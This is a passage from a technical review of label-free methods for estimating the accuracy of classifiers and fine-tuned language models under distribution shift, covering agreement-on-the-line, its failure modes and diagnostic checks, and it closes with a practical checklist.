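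Later work found a problem with how the critic learns. The disagreement rate changes in jumps, so gradient descent needs a smooth loss in its place. If $y$ is $h$'s answer, $K$ the number of labels and $s_k$ the critic's logit for label $k$, Rosenfeld and Garg use a loss proportional to

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}s_k\right)\right).$$

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two labels, training with this loss can fail to find the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. The loss compares $s_y$ with the average of the other logits, but the critic disagrees whenever any other logit is higher than $s_y$. For example, if $s_y$ is 1 and the other two logits are 4 and −4, the critic disagrees, but the loss is 1.31. Marchant and colleagues replace it with $-\log(1-p_y)$,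 where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for $y$, which gives a loss of 0.05 in the same example.

If the critic misses the largest discrepancy, the error limit is too low and the true error may exceed it. The new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models, but the limits still failed more often than intended when $\delta$ was small. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) proposed a less pessimistic version for data where the two sources overlap, but Marchant and colleagues show that its loss has the same flaw.

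The flaw would matter for the text tasks in the 2024 comparison, which all have more than two possible answers. Marchant and colleagues ran their experiments on images and heart-disease records, so the corrected method is also untested on fine-tuned language models.

### Agreement between whole sets of probabilities

Ordinary agreement ignores how sure the models are. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compare the two models' full probabilities instead. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance,

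$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\sqrt{h_k(x)}-\sqrt{h'_k(x)}\right)^2}.$$

In a two-label task, if one model gives a label a probability of 99% and another gives it 55%, the models agree completely by the usual measure, but their Hellinger distance is 0.44. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the models disagree completely by that measure, but the distance is only 0.01.

Schirmer and colleagues tested ALine-D with 19 image networks. The Hellinger version had the smallest percentage error on 17 of the 22 corrupted CIFAR sets where every measure showed a strong linear relationship. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, however, ordinary agreement had the lower median error, 8.05% against 10.15%. The percentages aren't fully comparable, because they define the error separately for each measure, and a good estimate of the Hellinger error isn't necessarily a good estimate of accuracy. They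 also tested pairs that included a CLIP model with a trained head, but no language models.

### Newer scores for classifiers

Deng and colleagues add a second signal to confidence, which they call dispersity: how evenly a model spreads its answers over the classes. A model that confidently puts nearly every new image in one class is probably wrong about many of them. To combine the two signals, they put the model's probabilities in a matrix $P$, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $k$ classes, and compute

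$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. With 100 inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the model assigns 100% probability to one class on every input and predicts each class 50 times. It is 0.71 if the model assigns 100% to the same class every time, and 0.5 if it assigns 50% to each class every time.

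Across all of Deng and colleagues' image tests of one model on many datasets, their score had an average R² of 0.984 with true accuracy, compared with 0.891 for ATC. For ranking many models on one dataset, its average rank correlation was 0.883, compared with 0.760 for ATC. These are correlations, so a team would still need labelled datasets to convert the score into an accuracy estimate. The score was also less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Deng and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned language models. The score would be poorly suited to predicting answer spans, because a position in a passage isn't a class with a fixed meaning.

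*ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from logits, and its test datasets include Amazon reviews. Its two versions had smaller errors than the older ATC method on CIFAR-10.2 images but larger errors on the corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

*An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating the accuracy of fine-tuned models that turn questions into database queries. The method trains a separate predictor on synthetic datasets for which the model's accuracy is known. The predictor learns how accuracy depends on the difference between the training data and each new dataset, as measured by their embeddings. Once trained, it needs only unlabelled questions, but someone has to create the synthetic datasets first.

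### Which method to use

For question answering, ALine is the best-supported method if a team has at least three suitably diverse models. It can estimate F1, and it needs only the models' answers, not their probabilities. For natural language inference, raw agreement may be enough. The team can check this by comparing agreement with accuracy on its ID validation set. If the two differ widely, raw agreement needs a correction.

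A team with only one model can use a confidence method if it has access to the model's probabilities. DOC-Feat is the better choice for answer spans, since it beat ATC on three of the four SQuAD shifts. The evidence for classifiers is mixed. Of the three methods, AC did best on SNLI, while ATC did best on most of the 2022 image shifts.

A team can choose the best of several models without knowing their exact accuracy. Where out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the team can pick the model with the highest ID accuracy. Raw agreement can also rank models well even when it gives the wrong accuracy for each. On RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells, Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.979 between agreement and accuracy, despite poor calibration. In the 2022 comparison, accuracy estimates from raw agreement on the same dataset were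 off by 8.7 points on average.

When overestimating accuracy would cause serious problems, an upper bound on the error is more suitable than any of these estimates. The team should use the corrected loss. It should also try the bound on a text dataset with known answers first, because the evidence for the bound comes from other kinds of data.

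## When the estimate is wrong, and which checks reveal it

Agreement-on-the-line gives a reliable estimate only when accuracy and agreement follow the same line. On some shifts, both scatter. If the models are too alike, agreement follows a clear line with the wrong slope. In some tasks, OOD accuracy scatters or falls as ID accuracy rises. The usual check, the R² of the agreement line, detects scatter in agreement but not a wrong slope. When the problem is only in accuracy, R² can reveal it in some cases but not others.

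### Neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Mehra and colleagues excluded every shift with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less from the main comparison and reported those results separately. All twelve excluded shifts are image shifts, tested on CLIP probes with random heads. The table shows the MAPE in percent. The suffix C marks the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. iWildCam consists of photos from wildlife cameras.

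| Shift | Agreement R² | ALine-D | ALine-S | Raw agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.59 | 56.67 | 41.85 | 42.77 |
| CIFAR-10C, glass blur | 0.89 | 44.24 | 44.97 | 31.24 | 33.58 |
| CIFAR-10C, shot noise | 0.89 | 45.02 | 37.60 | 27.70 | 28.25 |
| CIFAR-10C, speckle noise | 0.90 | 36.67 | 30.13 | 23.45 | 22.72 |
| CIFAR-100C, Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 34.98 | 32.21 | 28.88 | 21.18 |
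| CIFAR-100C, glass blur | 0.93 | 66.03 | 63.45 | 42.41 | 25.47 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 50.10 | 47.26 | 73.47 | 13.21 |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 74.20 | 71.84 | 100.32 | 15.97 |
| ImageNet-C, impulse noise | 0.88 | 62.86 | 59.68 | 87.83 | 16.54 |
| ImageNet-C, shot noise | 0.88 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 78.37 | 14.66 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 22.05 | 25.29 | 46.42 | 37.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 10.14 | 6.44 | 13.26 | 6.46 |

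ATC, which estimates accuracy from a model's confidence, had a smaller error than both versions of ALine on ten of the twelve shifts. On all six CIFAR shifts, even raw agreement had a smaller error than ALine, so fitting a line made the estimate worse. A low R² is a good reason to try ATC instead, but ATC's error of 43% on CIFAR-10C with Gaussian noise is also too large to be useful.

The team can't tell from a low R² how large the error is. On CIFAR-100C, R² was 0.93 for both Gaussian noise and glass blur, yet ALine-D was off by 35% on the noise and 66% on the blur. Camelyon17 had by far the lowest R² but the smallest error, at 10%. ALine-D's error was 13% to 18% for the four OfficeHome training styles, which all passed the R² check.

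Part of the explanation is that these errors are percentages of the true accuracy. Camelyon17 has only two labels, so a model that guesses is right about half the time, and an error of ten points is 20% of its true accuracy. If a model is right on 20% of badly damaged ImageNet pictures, the same error is 50%. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in points for ordinary image networks. Its ALine-D estimates were off by 13 points on Camelyon17 and 6 on ImageNet-C, so Camelyon17 was the worse case in points.

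Noise is a good example of why a line can break. Take two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If a shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, every classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is multiplied by the same factor, $\alpha/\gamma$. Miller, Taori and colleagues proved in 2021 that all classifiers then lie on one line with that slope. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction breaks this condition, because it changes the shape of the covariance as well as its size.

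For instance, suppose one classifier relies on a feature with mean 2 and variance 4, and another on a feature with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. Both are right 84% of the time. Adding noise with variance 1 raises the variances to 5 and 1.25. Accuracy then falls to 81% for the first classifier and 67% for the second, a difference that ID accuracy can't predict.

R² can also be low for harmless reasons. It depends on the scatter around the line relative to the spread along it, so it falls when the models cover a narrow range of accuracies. For example, if the points scatter by 0.05 on the probit scale around a line with a slope of 0.87, R² is about 0.71 when the standard deviation of the ID agreements is 0.09, and 0.96 when it is 0.27. Widening the range of ID accuracies is therefore a good first step when R² is low. A nearly flat line also has a low R², even if every point lies close to it.

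None of the six text shifts in the 2024 comparison fell below the cut-off. Among its language models, only the zero-shot OLMo checkpoints had a clearly weak agreement line. So there is little evidence on how well the R² check works for fine-tuned language models.

### Agreement follows a clear line with the wrong slope

An ensemble with too little diversity can pass the R² check and still give estimates that are far too high, as in the invented example with a line near the diagonal. A team without OOD labels has to look for other signs of this error.

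A slope near 1 combined with very high agreement may be a sign that the estimate is wrong. High agreement on ID data isn't enough, because sound ensembles can have it too. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI with different random heads and data orders, yet two models gave the same label on 93.1% of examples on average. At their accuracy of about 84%, independent errors would have produced about 72% agreement. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 are arguably mislabeled, so good models would all be marked wrong on them.

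The combination is still ambiguous, because a mild shift also leaves agreement almost unchanged. A team can compare agreement with the models' confidence. If confidence falls sharply on the new data but agreement doesn't, at least one of the two signals is misleading, and the team needs labels to find out which. Mehra and colleagues calculated estimates from both agreement and confidence, but didn't use a conflict between them as a warning.

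Refitting the line with new random heads is a more direct check. If the old runs shared a starting head and the new ones don't, a clear drop in the slope suggests that the old runs shared too many mistakes. Mehra and colleagues saw this drop when they compared ensembles of CLIP probes and of GPT-2 models. Detecting the drop requires no labels, although they used labels to establish which line was right. They didn't test how often the check would flag a good ensemble or miss a bad one.

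A team can build a version of this check into one ensemble by training two runs from each of five heads, with different data orders. Five of the 45 pairs then share a head. If those five agree clearly more on OOD data than the other 40, shared heads are inflating agreement, and the team should fit the line without those five pairs. This design is also untested, and it can't detect errors that all ten models inherit from the base model.

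Adding a second base model could reveal errors inherited from the first, but the result is harder to interpret. The agreement line may move because the first ensemble was too uniform, or because the second base has a different accuracy line. If it doesn't move, the two bases may make the same mistakes. In 2024, Mehra and colleagues found matching lines in mixed ensembles, but they didn't test whether adding a base exposes a bad single-base ensemble.

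Calibration isn't a good substitute for these checks. Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models better on RxRx1, a set of cell images, than on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in styles such as drawings, even though calibration was much worse on RxRx1. Measuring calibration on the new data would also require labels.

### Accuracy scatters although ID scores are equal

HANS tests whether models rely on shared words instead of grammar. McCoy and colleagues found that their BERT models scored fairly consistently on five of its six main categories. On the sixth, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, although the models' MNLI accuracies were nearly equal.

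The average over the six categories, about 57%, hides much of this because a 50-point difference in one category changes it by only about eight points. An estimate for a whole dataset can therefore be nearly right while a model fails on one kind of input.

McCoy and colleagues didn't report agreement on HANS, but the accuracies they reported limit its possible values. HANS has two possible answers, because the scoring merges "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that gets 0% of the subject-object swaps right and one that gets 66% right can agree on at most 34% of them, while two models near 0% must agree almost always. If ID agreement is close to 93% for every pair, the points form a nearly vertical column and R² is low, so the usual check would probably have given a warning. The 100 models are public, so researchers could test this without training anything.

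*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes separate basins in the loss surface, which suggests another check. A team could average the weights of two runs and measure the loss on ID data. If the loss rises sharply, the two runs have probably learned different solutions. This check wouldn't show which run is better, and the paper didn't use it to estimate accuracy.

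### Accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises

A model can raise its ID accuracy by learning a pattern that causes errors on OOD data. For example, if cows stand on grass in the fine-tuning images and on sand in the new ones, relying more on the background raises the model's accuracy on the first set and lowers it on the second.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals with a recipe very close to the one recommended for fine-tuned models. They took ten image networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, froze them, and trained new randomly initialized heads for one to ten epochs. They used ten head seeds for each network and training length, giving 1,000 linear probes. For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The head's seed made little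 difference.

The trend became clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 probes at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further. A plot of only the ordinary probes trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, showed a vertical column and no reversal. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could have missed reversals because they sampled too few kinds of models.

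They also tested five other datasets and found some degree of reversal on four, including WildTime-arXiv, a set of research papers from different years. In another group's published results, they found a reversed trend on three natural language inference benchmarks. The trend was rising on that group's question-answering tests, which had milder shifts. This suggests more caution with natural language inference than with SQuAD-Shifts, though it doesn't show how common reversals are.

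*Accuracy on the wrong line* identifies conditions under which OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises. In one experiment, networks classified coloured digits as below five or not. Colour was correlated with the label, and some training labels were wrong. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

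A second experiment used more than 400 fine-tuned image networks on satellite pictures in which the region was correlated with the label. Half the training labels were noisy. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Among those that hadn't, because of early stopping, a smaller size or stronger regularisation, OOD accuracy still rose with ID accuracy, though less clearly than without noise. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

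Light fine-tuning may offer some protection, since a small head, or a model trained for only a few epochs, often can't memorise wrong labels. But this is an inference from the satellite experiment, and the tissue probes of Teney and colleagues reversed after only a few epochs.

Neither study measured agreement. If models that follow a misleading pattern make independent mistakes among many labels, agreement should fall along with accuracy. With two labels, however, models that are usually wrong also usually agree, because there is only one wrong label to choose. If their errors are independent, two models that are each right 19% of the time agree 69% of the time, the same as two models that are each right 81% of the time.

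This can mislead badly, as the invented example below shows. Its three models choose between two possible answers and make independent errors, and the best model on ID data is the worst on OOD data.

| Model | ID accuracy | True OOD accuracy | ALine-S estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| B | 85% | 20% | 85% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 92% |

The pairs agree on 71%, 74% and 78% of ID inputs and on 62%, 66% and 74% of OOD inputs. The agreement line rises and has an R² of 0.99, while the accuracy line falls. If the models shared a misleading pattern, they would agree even more often. The example is extreme in that all three models do worse than guessing, but the BERT models also did on subject-object swaps in HANS, where they averaged only 19%.

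On Camelyon17, low agreement R² values are a warning that the estimate may be wrong. Mehra and colleagues found 0.59 with CLIP probes, and Kim and colleagues found 0.15 with ordinary networks. Neither value comes from the probes of Teney and colleagues, whose accuracy reversed, so it remains open whether those probes would also have had low agreement R².

### Accuracy follows a line for a bad reason

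An accuracy line can also look strong because many models have failed in the same way. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) turned rows of US census data into sentences and used language models to convert each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained classifiers on these numbers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The training data came from California, and the test data came from California and five other places.

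In one case with Puerto Rico as the OOD data, 125 of 203 classifiers gave the same answer, "less than $50,000", for all or nearly all inputs. Their accuracy was therefore the share of people in that group, which was 62% in California and 89% in Puerto Rico. Because their points lay on top of one another, they raised the R² of the accuracy line, although the remaining classifiers were not close to a line. The failed classifiers also seemed to be among the best in Puerto Rico.

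Mattioli and colleagues didn't measure agreement, but some of it can be worked out from their counts. Two classifiers that give the same single answer to every input agree 100% of the time. With 125 such models out of 203, about 38% of all pairs would have an agreement of 100% or close to it on both datasets. The fit fails if agreement is exactly 100%. If it is slightly lower, these pairs would form a dense cluster near the diagonal that could largely determine the fitted line.

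A team can find this problem without labels by counting how often each model gives each answer. A score that weights both classes equally also reveals it. A classifier that always answers "less than $50,000" has 89% accuracy in Puerto Rico, but its F1 scores for the two classes average only 47%.

### When the relation between text and answer changes

Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but not always that the correct answers have. Lee and colleagues used this to explain why disagreement followed a line in their image experiments when prediction error didn't.

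Another kind of method showed a similar blind spot in a more recent test with a language model. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on altered versions of them. They estimated performance on the altered problems by giving more weight to results on the MATH problems that most resembled them. The estimates were too optimistic, especially where the alteration changed the logic needed to solve the problem. The overestimate was smaller where the alteration changed only surface details such as the numbers.

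To allow for differences that the text representation misses, they add a penalty to the estimated loss:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{estimated loss} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu.$$

The data determine $\sigma$, which measures how poorly the representation predicts the outcome, and $\nu$, which measures how unevenly the method has to weight the original examples. The other three factors describe the missing information: how much it would explain about the outcome ($C_Y$) and about the shift ($C_D$), and how closely the two are related ($\rho$). A team has to assume values for these three. If it has labels from the new data, it can instead raise the penalty until the bound equals the measured loss to find out how much the adjustment missed. Lin and colleagues didn't test agreement, but no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can rule out this kind of change.

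### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation can repair a weak line by adjusting the models to unlabelled OOD inputs as they process them. A simple version changes the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using averages stored during training. It replaces those averages with ones computed from the new data. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the layers' scaling weights to make the model's predictions more confident.

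Kim and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine image shifts. On Camelyon17, TENT raised R² from 0.15 to 0.97 for the agreement line and from 0.33 to 0.97 for the accuracy line. ALine-D's average error fell from 13.5 points to 2.3 with TENT and to 1.4 with ETA, a related method. TENT also raised the networks' average accuracy from 66% to 86%.

Adaptation can straighten the line without closing the accuracy gap. On ImageNet-C with shot noise, the line was strong after adaptation even though a gap of about 40 points remained between ID and OOD accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain this with the condition from the theory above, that a shift may change the size of the means and covariances but not their direction or shape. They compared the class means and covariances of features from clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match. After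 adaptation with TENT, the similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances.

A stronger linear trend didn't always make the estimate more accurate. On iWildCam, ALine-D's error was 2.8 points before adaptation and 3.0 after TENT. On ImageNet-C, updating only the stored averages left the error at about 6 points.

The remedy may not carry over to language models, because BERT, GPT-2 and OPT use layer normalisation, which rescales each input separately and has no stored averages to replace. In image models with layer normalisation, adaptation strengthened the lines less consistently. A method that adapts only the final classifier also did worse on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement, compared with 0.99 for both after updating batch normalisation.

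In the closest test on text, Mattioli and colleagues tried three adaptation methods, including TENT, on the census sentences. None strengthened the accuracy line across 288 adapted classifiers. These were small networks trained on fixed text embeddings, and the study didn't measure agreement, so it, like the other study, isn't a direct test of fine-tuned language models. After adaptation, the estimate applies to the adapted model, not the original.

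### What a small labelled sample can settle

A random sample of labelled OOD examples can reveal every failure described here, if the estimate is far enough off. With 100 labels, the standard error of a measured accuracy is 4.9 points for a model that is right 60% of the time and 4.0 points for one that is right 80% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore about ±10 and ±8 points.

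If ALine estimates a model's accuracy at 78% but the true accuracy is 68%, a sample of 100 labelled examples would show a statistically significant difference from the estimate about 60% of the time, and a sample of 200 almost 90% of the time. So when a team has labelled only 100 examples, a result consistent with the estimate is only modest evidence for it.

The team should draw the main sample at random, since hand-picking hard or easy examples would bias the score. It can then label a few more examples of each kind of input it is worried about. Twenty examples of one kind are too few to measure accuracy well, but they can reveal a collapse. If the model gets all twenty wrong, its accuracy on that kind of input is very probably below 14%.

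To choose between two models, the team needs fewer labels if it labels only inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose the models agree on 90% of 10,000 inputs. With 100 labels drawn at random from the whole set, the estimated difference in accuracy has a standard error of up to about three points. If the 100 labels are drawn at random from the 1,000 disagreements instead, the standard error is at most one point.

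### Checklist

1. **Inspect the answers.** Count how often each model gives each label or leaves an answer empty. Set aside models that answer nearly everything in the same way.
2. **Check how the runs differ.** Confirm that each started from its own random head, and that their ID accuracies cover a wide range.
3. **Fit the agreement line and look at its R².** If it is 0.95 or less, add models with other ID accuracies. If it stays low, don't use the estimate.
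4. **Question a line near the diagonal.** Refit it with fresh heads and, if possible, a second base model, and compare it with the change in confidence. These checks are plausible but untested as alarms.
5. **Look for shortcuts.** List patterns that predict the answer in the fine-tuning data but might mislead on the new data, such as shared words in inference tasks. Write a few test cases for each.
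6. **Label at least 100 random OOD examples, and preferably 200.** Score all the models on them, including runs stopped early and late, because a reversed trend may appear only between different training lengths.
7. **If the sample clearly contradicts the estimate, use the sample.** Label more examples if its margin of error is too wide for the decision.
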